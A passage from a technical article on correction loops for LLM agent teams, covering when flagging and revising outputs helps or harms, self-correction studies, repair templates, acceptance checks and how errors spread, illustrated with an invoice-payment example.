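| Agent | Alone | Perfect failure prediction | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
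| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

With perfect prediction, d is zero and the gain from rollback without an explanation reaches its maximum, p·r. Only repairing more of the failures could raise that maximum.

### A rule for a single flag

The condition p > d / (r + d) applies to a whole loop over whole tasks. A similar rule applies to one step at a time:

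benefit = (share of steps that are faulty × share of those that the detector flags × chance that revision repairs them) − (share that are sound × share of those that the detector flags × chance that revision spoils them).

The previous section used a detector that flags 60% of faulty steps and 20% of sound ones, with 10% of all steps faulty. Suppose the correction agent repairs 30% of the faulty outputs it receives and spoils 10% of the sound ones. Then

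0.10 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.018 and 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.018.

In 1,000 steps, the loop repairs 18 errors and creates 18 new ones, so the total number of errors is unchanged. This happens even though the correction agent is three times as likely to repair a faulty output as to break a correct one.

The same rule can start from the flag. If f is the share of flags that are right, c the chance of a repair and h the chance that revision spoils a sound output, then revision helps on average when

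f > h / (c + h).

Here the break-even point is 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%, exactly the share of this detector's flags that are right. With the same detector, a more cautious correction agent that spoiled 5% of the sound outputs instead of 10% would fix nine more outputs than it spoiled per 1,000 steps.

The chance of repair should count only errors that the agent would not have fixed without help.

### A likely failure is not always worth acting on

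The rule for a single flag uses an average chance of repair, but this chance can differ greatly between two steps with the same risk of failure. One run may be stuck on a problem that a hint would solve, while another may already be impossible to repair.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this by replaying ALFWorld runs to the same point and trying each available action from there. The agent could continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. Each attempt received a score that included the cost of the handoff and of every extra step. The value of intervening at a point h in the run is

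τ(h) = Q(intervene, h) − Q(continue, h),

where Q is the expected score after that choice. A failure predictor estimates only how the run will go if the agent continues. Among states where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing off was the best choice in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the predictor's score didn't separate the two groups. Recalibrating the score can't fix this, because it changes the numbers without changing the order of the states.

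They then trained the same kind of model on the same inputs to predict the value of intervening instead of the chance of failure. Its average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The expert in this test was ideal, which makes intervention unusually valuable. The gains were small on maths and general-knowledge questions, where the only intervention was to have the model check its own answer.

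The step that contains the error may not be the best place to intervene. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of advice at every step before the last in 1,864 runs, producing about 82,000 alternative endings. In their closer analysis of AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the signals that best predicted failure were not the best at locating the steps where advice helped. In runs that could still be saved, the first error usually came in the last third, but advice helped most in the middle. Advice helped less at steps judged incorrect than at steps judged correct.

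*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that the same measure of uncertainty predicted a benefit from extra computation in some settings and harm in others, sometimes on the same task with a different model. A threshold that works for one agent may therefore pick out the wrong steps for another.

### Setting the threshold by what is at stake

So far, a missed error and a spoiled output have counted equally. With unequal costs, the benefit of revision becomes

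(errors repaired × cost of a missed error) − (sound outputs spoiled × cost of a spoiled output) − cost of the revisions themselves.

The table below applies this to the three thresholds from the previous section, again with a 30% chance of repair and a 10% chance of spoiling a sound output. The figures are for 1,000 steps, and the net columns leave out the cost of running the correction agent.

| Sound steps flagged | Errors repaired | Sound outputs spoiled | Net benefit at equal costs | Net benefit if a missed error costs ten times as much |
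|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 18 | 0 | 162 |
| 5% | 8.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 82.5 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 32.1 |

If a missed error and a spoiled sound output are equally harmful, the middle of the three thresholds is best. Lowering it so that the detector flags 20% of sound steps would repair 9.3 more errors but spoil 13.5 more sound outputs. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a spoiled output, the lower threshold is better.

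The stakes rise when agents act directly. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from an AI policy nonprofit, lists financial loss and safety risks among the possible results of a failure. But high stakes alone don't justify letting a correction agent rewrite more outputs. If the agent can change the amount of a payment, spoiling a correct payment may do as much harm as missing a wrong one, which brings the ratio of the two harms back to one to one. A low threshold makes sense when a flag only triggers a pause and a check, because the worst result of a false flag is a short delay.

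Suppose a check costs $5 of somebody's time and finds 90% of errors. An error in the invoice would make the company overpay by $9,000, which it might never get back, so the check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 5 / (0.9 × 9,000), or about 1 in 1,600. If an error in a draft sentence would cost $10 to fix later, the chance would have to be above 5 / (0.9 × 10), or about 56%.

Often nobody can quantify the harm the errors do. Li and colleagues instead limit how many successful runs the loop may disturb. Their system, VoS, learns from the alternative endings to estimate how much advice would help at each step. It takes the highest estimate from each successful training run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would exceed it. This share, called the harm budget, was between 5% and 30%, and the system selected the value that gave the best results in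 training. In most settings, removing the limit reduced the gain. New tasks may differ from the training runs, so the loop may still disturb more successful runs than the budget allows.

### Alternatives to revising

Passing the output along unchanged is the right choice when too few flags are correct or the correction agent is too likely to do harm. It also gives the agent that produced the output a chance to recover. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) copied 200 runs just before their system offered advice and let one copy of each continue without the advice. Within ten steps, 67 of these 200 copies had recovered from the flagged problem.

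Holding an output for a check is safer than rewriting it, but a hold with no explanation can leave the agent unable to proceed. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a system that blocks suspect tool calls. With only a generic alarm, the agent had no information about what to fix, its retries were muddled, and the rate of false blocks was 9.4%. Feedback about the specific problem cut this rate to 2.9% and raised the share of completed runs to 22.1%. On unfamiliar kinds of task, only about 2% of runs succeeded regardless of the feedback.

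Asking a person makes sense when an error would have serious consequences and the person knows something the agents don't. But people have limited time, and asking more often doesn't necessarily bring more success. *Calibration Is Not Control* examines a similar choice, whether to hand a task to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, rather than to a person. On 300 new ALFWorld tasks, a controller that handed off whenever failure looked likely did so in 48% of runs and succeeded in 37%. A controller trained on the results of handing off did so in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%. Handing off every task gave a 40% success rate. Both controllers could also quit, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handoffs.

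If the whole approach has gone wrong, restarting may work better than correcting one step. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small monitor to stop software agents that were likely to fail. When the goal was to save compute, they let it wrongly stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. When the goal was to solve more problems, they allowed about 25%, since a stopped run would get another chance. At this looser setting, restarting with the option of using the old code edits raised one agent's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the edits reached only 66.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from making them available. The new attempt did not see the old reasoning, which could have led it into the same mistake.

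Running several attempts and selecting one leaves each attempt undisturbed. Vasudev and colleagues recommend it when d is greater than r, and their estimates for it, which assume perfect selection, are the highest in the HotPotQA comparison. Their actual critic was far from perfect. When one run of a task succeeded and another failed, it picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to expect near-perfect selection. The method also takes at least twice as much compute, and it suits text, such as drafts of an approval, better than actions, because two attempts at a payment could pay the supplier twice.

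### Whether better advice does less harm

The results from Vasudev and colleagues could understate how well correction loops work in general. Their critic was very small, and it gave the agent no explanation. All the agents ran in one framework, smolagents, and may respond to interruptions differently in other frameworks.

The critic's size probably did not limit its predictions. Vasudev and colleagues also trained versions with 14 billion parameters, and the best reached an AUC-ROC of 92.7%, slightly below the small one. They had only about 4,000 training examples, which may not have been enough for the larger model to show an advantage. The experiment tested only how well larger critics predict failure, so they might still give better advice.

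When the appended warning on HotPotQA also included an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it had alone. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. A longer message can evidently do more damage than a short one, especially if the model writing it knows no more than the agent.

Sentry gives its agents more guidance: a diagnosis of the problem, lessons from earlier recoveries of the same kind, and a suggestion for how to proceed. Of the 200 copied runs, 121 recovered with its advice, compared with 67 without. Of the 133 that failed without advice, 66 recovered with it (r = 50%), while 12 of the 67 that recovered without advice failed with it (d = 18%). The break-even failure rate is therefore 27%. The actual rate without advice was 66.5%, so advice was clearly worthwhile at these points.

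These rates aren't directly comparable with those from Vasudev and colleagues. They cover only the moments when Sentry chose to act, and an agent counted as recovered if Sentry's own model judged that it had got past the immediate problem. The final task scores are stronger evidence. The copy with advice did better in 74 cases, worse in 25 and the same in 101. The agents were also weak, so there were many failures to repair. The base agent earned an average reward of 0.170 out of 1 on WebShop, a simulated online store. Sentry raised this to 0.468. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether advice was needed, the reward fell to 0.136, so even the better advice did harm when the system gave it all the time.

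Training the adviser on the agent's results also seems to help. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model according to whether an agent succeeded after reading its advice. They then let agents decide when to consult it. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the much larger model Kimi K3 scored 38.6% alone, 30.2% with an untrained second copy of itself as adviser, and 51.0% with the small trained adviser, even though that adviser had been trained with a different agent.

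This is good evidence that an agent can use advice well if the advice is suitable, and that a stronger adviser isn't necessarily better. The gains were smaller when the agents had to search Wikipedia instead of a supplied set of passages. On one web research benchmark, an adviser trained on the supplied passages lowered another agent's score from 48.8% to 44.5%. Polezhaev and colleagues report net success rates, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from fewer disruptions.

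VoS gives more informed advice and limits harm. The agent's own model writes the advice with the added help of a list of mistakes that the agent has made on other tasks. VoS raised scores by an average of 7.8 points across 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and timing, and lowered none. But giving the same kind of advice in every AppWorld run lowered one agent's score by 9.9 points. When Li and colleagues reran the agents from the same points without advice, scores also rose on some benchmarks, so some of the gain came from trying again. After they subtracted that effect, VoS still beat the competing methods in 10 of the 12 settings, although in one of them the advice added nothing.

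Evidence from everyday use is encouraging but less complete. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents and adds specific guidance when they loop, misuse tools or ignore instructions. An LLM judge marked 91% of 5,194 runs as recovered after a single intervention. This figure has no comparison group and, as *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out, covers only the next 15 steps, not the whole task. The judged runs came from a 15-day trial that also compared sessions with and without Wink. Sessions with Wink had fewer failed tool calls, used less text and needed less intervention from engineers, and all three differences were statistically significant. This comparison is better evidence of a net benefit than the 91% because it included sessions that Wink never interrupted and any that it interrupted by mistake.

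## What a correction agent can and cannot repair

A correction agent has to notice that an output is wrong and then produce the right one, and it can do the first without the second. Asked to recheck the $10,000 invoice total, it might see that the figure is too high and change it to $100, another wrong figure. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark built from rebus puzzles, points to two ways a model can fail after spotting a conflict. It may not think of a better answer, or it may think of one and not adopt it.

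### When the new answer is also wrong

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, counted how often a changed answer was right. They gave five models maths and science questions and had them reconsider their answers in one of two ways. In self-correction, a single agent reviewed its own answer once. In debate, three agents read one another's answers and answered again, over five rounds. Each reconsidered answer fell under one of four outcomes:

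- The answer was right, and the agent kept it.
- The answer was wrong, and the agent kept it.
- The agent changed a wrong answer to the right one.
- The agent changed the answer, and the new one was wrong (a miscorrection).

The results cover 14 cohorts, each a combination of model, question set and method. In every cohort, most of the changed answers were wrong. The share ran from 53% to 94%. These are the eight debate cohorts, where MATH is a set of competition-style problems, GPQA a set of graduate-level science questions and AIME a difficult school maths competition:

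| Model | Questions | Answers changed per round | Changed answers that were wrong | Accuracy change, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 11.9% | 93.7% | −9.0 points |
| gpt-4.1-nano | MATH (hard) | 13.4% | 80.3% | −1.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | MATH (hard) | 9.2% | 78.7% | −1.0 |
| gpt-4.1 | GPQA | 8.4% | 66.9% | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MATH (hard) | 3.1% | 73.1% | +0.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | MATH (hard) | 1.3% | 64.4% | +1.8 |
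| Gemini-2.5-flash | GPQA | 1.7% | 53.5% | +5.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | AIME | 21.0% | 84.2% | +8.5 |

The models differed most in how often they changed an answer. On the same hard maths problems, gpt-4.1-nano changed its answers more than ten times as often as Gemini-2.5-flash. Differences in ability explain only part of this gap, since gpt-4.1 started with nearly the same accuracy as Gemini (76% against 79%) but changed its answers seven times as often.

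Accuracy can rise even when most changes are wrong. On AIME, 84% of gpt-4.1's changes were wrong, but its accuracy rose by 8.5 points, as the last row of the table shows. This contradicts the prediction by Nilayam and colleagues that extra agents, rounds or reviews cannot improve accuracy while most changes are wrong. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, and gpt-4.1 had few right answers to lose, so accuracy rose even though only about 68 of its 431 changes reached the right answer. Most of the gain came in the first round of debate, when each agent first saw the others' independent answers. Nilayam and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a kind of majority vote, which isn't available to a lone reviewer with no other answers to count.

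Changing one wrong answer to another can still do harm in a correction loop. An approver may trust a wrong total of $100 more if it has been revised, because someone appears to have checked it. Such a change can also help if it makes the error smaller. Paying $1,100 instead of $10,000 would be an improvement, even though a benchmark would mark both as wrong.

The fourth outcome also hides changes from right to wrong, the most damaging kind. The paper puts these at under 2% of all changes, but its own figures for gpt-4.1 don't fit that. When gpt-4.1 reviewed its own GPQA answers, it changed 21.65% of them, and 34% of the changes were right, so about 7.4% of all answers went from wrong to right. But accuracy fell by 2.0 points, which means that about 9.4% of all answers went from right to wrong, or 43% of the changes. Unreadable answers might account for some of the fall, but even if they accounted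 for all of it, about a third of the changes would have turned a right answer wrong. Using the 9.4% estimate, the recovery rate is about 22% and the disruption rate about 14%. At those rates, the review would have helped only if gpt-4.1 had initially failed more than 39% of the questions, and it failed 33.5%.

The paper also uses "detection" more loosely than other work does. A program compares the two answers and records a detection whenever they differ, whether the agent found a mistake, redid the sum differently or reformatted the result. In one case, it counted a move from 12π to 37.7 as a change of answer. Nilayam and colleagues also switched off Gemini's extended reasoning to match the OpenAI models, so their figures mainly describe a quick second look.

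### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a model can improve an answer just by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this kind of review usually lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

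Huang and colleagues traced the gains reported in earlier papers to how the experiments were set up. Some experiments used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. This raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%, but without the correct answer the score fell to 74.7%. Stopping this way kept every right answer from being revised, but a live loop has no answer key. Other papers compared many model calls with one or a few. A debate with nine responses scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Some gains came from a poor first prompt. On one writing task, revision had raised the score to 67.0% at best, while a clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without revision. Revising those drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

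Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. Correction did work when the model had trustworthy outside feedback, such as the result of running its code, or when developers had trained the model for it on a lot of data. It also worked on a few tasks that suit it unusually well, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one at a time. Feedback was the main limit on correction, because models were bad at telling what was wrong.

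The results in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) look much better. The paper's benchmark, CorrectBench, compares many correction methods across a range of models. On average, correction raised scores by 12.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on MATH, but lowered them by 1.4 on GSM8K.

The GPQA gain is probably inflated. The average score before correction was 18.6%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among the four options. This suggests that many first answers were unusable for reasons other than bad science, such as a missing or badly formatted final choice, which a second pass can fix without better reasoning. This is the same problem as the weak first prompt, or close to it. Several of the CorrectBench methods also search the web or run code, which provides the outside feedback that Kamoi and colleagues said was needed. The gains on MATH are more believable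 because they start from 75%.

Newer models do seem able to improve some answers unaided. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models and published how many answers moved in each direction. SAT problems ask for true or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions. The rates below follow from the published counts:

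| Model | Questions | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | SAT | 50% | 6% | +30.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 74% | 0% | +18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, multiple choice | 25% | 3% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE, multiple choice | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |

Correction by Claude Haiku 4.5 turned none of its right answers wrong on SAT but more than a third of them wrong on BBEH, presumably because it could check a SAT answer clause by clause. Stav and colleagues had two stronger models rate the BBEH tasks by how easy their answers are to verify, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the gain from correction. Correction raised scores by 12.7 points on average for calculations with dates and times, but lowered them by 4.3 points for movie recommendations, which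 offer little to check.

Two of the older objections still apply. The SAT revision prompt included an instruction to check every clause in turn, while the first prompt included only a request for an assignment that satisfied them all, so a better first prompt might have produced some of the gain. The experiments also did not include a majority vote over several first attempts.

An extra review has fewer errors left to catch when the answer comes from a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that such models correct themselves within 21–55% of their responses, compared with 3–15% for other models. Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains for reasoning models, and the Gemini Pro models in the table gained about a point outside SAT. These results agree with the small gain for Claude Opus 4.6 and the loss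 for GPT-5 mentioned earlier. A second call to a strong model for an unaided review brings little or no net gain on average.

### Who should do the revising

The agent that made the mistake has the most context, but it also has whatever caused the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in a model's own turn or in a user's message, and models corrected far fewer of the errors in their own turn. This is a strong reason to have a fresh agent review the output, or at least to present it to the original agent as someone else's work.

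The benefit is smaller for real mistakes. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A model can often fix a planted error, but it may lack the knowledge to fix its own. In that case, a second copy of the same model lacks it too. If the invoice reader can't read a smudged digit, a new agent running on the same model probably can't either.

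A stronger model should help with those cases. In the debates on hard maths problems, the share of changes that were wrong fell from 80% for gpt-4.1-nano, the weakest of the four models, to 64% for Gemini-2.5-flash. Tie and colleagues collected right and wrong answers from different models and tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in their set, could correct them. With web search, it repaired 47% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of the right ones. At those rates, revision repairs more answers than it spoils whenever more than about 9% of the original answers are wrong.

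But Claude might have got many of those questions right without seeing another answer. Kamoi and colleagues point out that correction by a different model can show whether the final result beats the alternatives, but not whether models improve their own work. The obvious alternative is to give the stronger model the task from the start. Using it only for corrections makes sense if it is too expensive to run on every step and the flags identify the steps that need it.

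### What the correction agent should have in front of it

A bare request to reconsider gives the agent no new information except a hint that something may be wrong, and the wording of that hint affects the result. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on 200 everyday-knowledge questions. The model's score fell from 84.0% to 81.5% when the prompt said that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and to 74.5% when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct and told the model to find the problems if it was wrong.

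*AhaPro* cites earlier work in which models corrected their answers to reasoning tasks better when told where the error was. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) builds on the same idea. When a solution fails its checks, one agent summarises the evidence of failure, and another uses the summary to fix the solution. For the invoice, a summary such as "40 × 25 is 1,000, but the stated total is 10,000" makes a bad repair unlikely.

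A wrong diagnosis can lead a correction agent to change a correct answer. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a failed repair in which the draft correctly gave n − j + 1 as the number of times each term appears in a double sum. The diagnosis was that this count should not depend on n, but it does, because a longer sum repeats each term more often. A correction agent that follows its instructions would replace the correct formula.

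Access to tools and sources makes the feedback less dependent on the model's opinion. CorrectBench includes Reflexion, a method designed to learn from outside feedback, in versions with and without external tools:

| Test | Change without tools | Change with tools |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −11.2 points | +7.2 |
| MATH | −10.1 | +6.2 |
| GSM8K | −18.8 | +3.4 |

The version without tools is a poor example of unaided correction because Tie and colleagues removed something the method depends on. Other unaided methods did better, and one method that used tools lost 9 points on GSM8K. Still, the comparison shows how badly a loop can perform when it prompts for revisions without supplying evidence.

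Tools can also miss errors. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that running tests on a program is better grounded than free-form criticism, but an incomplete set of tests gives only partial evidence. The correction agent for the invoice should have both a calculator and the invoice itself. With only the calculator, it could check that 40 × 25 is 1,000 but not whether the invoice says 40.

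### Permission to change nothing

A correction agent that receives a sound output should return it unaltered, as MASC's prompt allows, but some models often change it anyway. Stav and colleagues asked models to review the one-word clues they had chosen in Codenames, a word-association game. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues, but its score rose. A high rate of changes therefore doesn't show whether the original agents or the reviewer performed badly, so a developer who sees a correction agent changing nearly everything should compare the results before and after correction.

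The prompt can make it easier to leave an output alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its right answers. For BBEH and HLE, Stav and colleagues separated criticism from revision. They told the critic not to assume that the answer was right or wrong, to object only if it could name a specific mistake, and not to suggest a new answer. If the critic found no mistakes, it reported that there were none, and the reviser was instructed to keep the original reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones on the multiple-choice part of BBEH.

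The loop can also use a gate, rather than the correction agent, to decide whether to revise an answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tests gates that make this decision using only information available before the revision. They check whether the first answer is in the required format, how confident the model was in it, and how far ahead it was of the alternatives. Such a gate could distinguish answers that need reformatting from those that need rethinking.

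### Repair templates

A correction agent told to "fix" a step might rewrite half the task. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) limits the agent with a template for each type of error. It has 19 templates for one collection of failed runs and 13 for another, covering faults such as bad formatting, irrelevant searches and skipped verification. Each template contains an instruction and a check for the finished patch, and lists the details the repairing model must extract from the run and the actions it must not take.

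When a search is irrelevant, the repairing model must rewrite the query to target only what the task needs, keeping any source or time period the user required. It may not insert the answer, invent search results or add unrelated searches. The new query passes the check if it is relevant and still respects the user's limits. When a step goes ahead despite an ambiguity, the agent must instead ask for clarification. It may not make up an answer or carry on with a note that something was unclear.

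After the model writes a patch, a program applies simple rules to it. The patch can't be empty, it must differ from the original, and for some error types it must contain or omit particular words. If a patch fails, the model tries again. About 4% of patches never passed, rising to 11% in the worst category. A separate call to a language model then compares the patch with the original and judges whether the labelled error is gone.

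Hou and colleagues tested which errors cause which others by repairing an early error, continuing the run with the tools' original outputs, and checking whether the later error still appeared. In one collection, the later error disappeared in 57.5% of 294 trials. Some of those errors might have disappeared in any rerun, but the result suggests that a repair near the source can make several later repairs unnecessary. They leave a live repair loop to future work.

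Two of their rules would need to change in such a loop. The first requires every patch to change something, which was reasonable because people had already labelled the errors in that collection. A live loop gets many false flags, so the same rule would force the correction agent to alter sound outputs. Under the second, the judge must ignore every error except the labelled one. That suits an experiment about a single error, but in the payment system a revision could fix the total, wrongly change the supplier's bank details and still pass.

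A template for the invoice reader might look like this:

- Instruction: recalculate the total from the quantity and unit price on the invoice.
- Forbidden: changing the quantity, price, supplier or bank details, or approving the payment.
- Check: the total equals quantity times price, and every other field matches the original.
- If the original total already passes, return it unchanged.

### When a revision should replace the original

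A loop that puts every revision straight into the history is relying on the correction agent to be right. An acceptance check makes the revision earn its place. In the earlier example, a correction agent that repaired 30% of faulty outputs and spoiled 10% of sound ones made 18 repairs and 18 new errors. Suppose a check then accepts 90% of the good repairs and 20% of the spoiled outputs, and the loop keeps the original whenever the check rejects a revision. The loop now makes about 16 repairs and 4 new errors. The share of flags that must be right for revision to help drops from 25% to

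0.02 / (0.27 + 0.02) ≈ 7%.

A correction loop that would otherwise achieve nothing can improve outputs with an imperfect check, if the check rejects bad revisions much more often than good ones.

One simple rule is to score both versions and keep the original unless the revision scores clearly higher. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* requires the revision to beat the draft by at least 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the draft scored 0.168 and the revision 0.950, but an earlier version of the same scoring system put the gap at only 0.25. Since the gap depends so much on the scorer, a margin of 0.01 offers little protection against a biased one. A check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as arithmetic or a database lookup, is preferable where one exists.

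The loop must also check the new version from scratch. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* notes that the old verification plan may no longer apply once the answer has changed. *AMTFV* (2026), which uses mathematical tools to check solutions, verifies the new answer in the next round if the reviser changes it. If the reviser keeps the answer despite the failed check, the check itself may have been wrong, so the system improves the check, for example by covering all the possible cases instead of some of them.

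Careful checking can repair far more answers than it spoils. *BiVerify* (2026), which combines forward and backward verification of maths solutions, repaired 261 wrong answers and spoiled 22 right ones. Checking in both directions repaired 51 more answers than forward checking alone and spoiled the same number. But of the 288 wrong answers that were corrected at some point, 27 were wrong again by the end. A loop that keeps revising therefore needs to store its best-supported version as well as its latest.

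The invoice total is an easy case because arithmetic can check it, but arithmetic alone isn't enough:

| Proposed version | Quantity × price = total? | Quantity and price match the invoice? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units at $25, total $10,000 (original) | No | Yes | No |
| 40 units at $25, total $100 | No | Yes | No |
| 400 units at $25, total $10,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 40 units at $25, total $1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

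The third version is the dangerous one because a correction agent told only that the numbers don't add up could change the quantity to make them match. The result would pass the arithmetic check, but the company would still overpay the supplier by $9,000. The loop needs to compare the quantity and price with the invoice, and ideally with the company's own purchase order, since the supplier may also have made a mistake.

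Sometimes neither the original output nor the correction can be verified. The scan may be illegible, or the invoice may give a single sum for "services" with no quantity or unit price to check it against. Neither the correction agent's confidence nor the fact that its figure came second is a good reason to prefer that figure. The loop should keep the original, mark it as unverified and look for better evidence, such as a clean copy from the supplier. Other agents can carry on in the meantime if the output is a sentence in an internal draft, but if the next step is a payment, the harness should hold it until somebody has confirmed the amount.

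## How correction loops can multiply mistakes

A correction loop can leave more errors in a task than the agents would have made without it. Each revision may introduce a mistake into a correct output, and agents that read the revised version may build on that mistake. The loop may then flag and revise their work too. How far the errors spread depends partly on how language models behave when their history already contains mistakes.

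### How an error spreads without a loop

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. This calculation assumes that a mistake at step 10 doesn't make a mistake at step 11 any more likely.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested that assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplies one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The scoring counts only new mistakes. If the model reports 67 when the total should be 57, then correctly adds −64 to get 3, the second turn counts as right.

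Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

To test whether the growing length of the history explained this drop in accuracy, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length accounted for some of the drop. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its history contains its own earlier errors. A likely reason is that training teaches models to continue a text plausibly, and another wrong total is a plausible continuation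 of a series of wrong totals.

Larger models coped much better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no injected errors, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of injected errors rose.

Thinking (extended reasoning before each answer) did help. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals.

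That result doesn't extend to every kind of history. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing their own. These are the results on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, with 16 attempts at each:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
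| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

GPT-5 lost the least, and on one of the other three competitions it gained a point when shown one wrong draft. Qwen3-32B lost more than 20 points, although it belongs to the family that Sinha and colleagues found immune.

The difference probably comes from what the history contains. In the running-sum task, the history holds only totals, which a thinking model can ignore and recompute. Cheng and colleagues supplied complete solutions, which contain reasoning that a model can copy. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, models that saw a wrong draft wrote solutions closer to it in structure than the solutions written from scratch. An agent team's shared history includes explanations and plans, so it looks more like this second case.

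Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from AgentErrorBench and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These are judgements about failed runs, with no comparison runs without the early error, so they can't show that the first error caused the later ones.

Not every error spreads. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that planted an error in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. A judge model classified 27% of the continuations as correcting the error, 45% as reaching the right answer without addressing it, and 28% as carrying it through to a wrong answer. A simpler set of rules put the last group at 43%, so the proportions depend a good deal on how the continuations are classified.

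### From one agent to a team

An error can spread faster in a team because several agents may read the same message. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which three agents each write a biography of the computer scientist David S. Johnson. One agent invents a detail about his doctorate, and after one exchange of messages the detail appears in all three biographies.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits a mathematical model to this kind of spread. In the early stages, each round multiplies the number of errors by about

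(1 − δ) + βρ(A),

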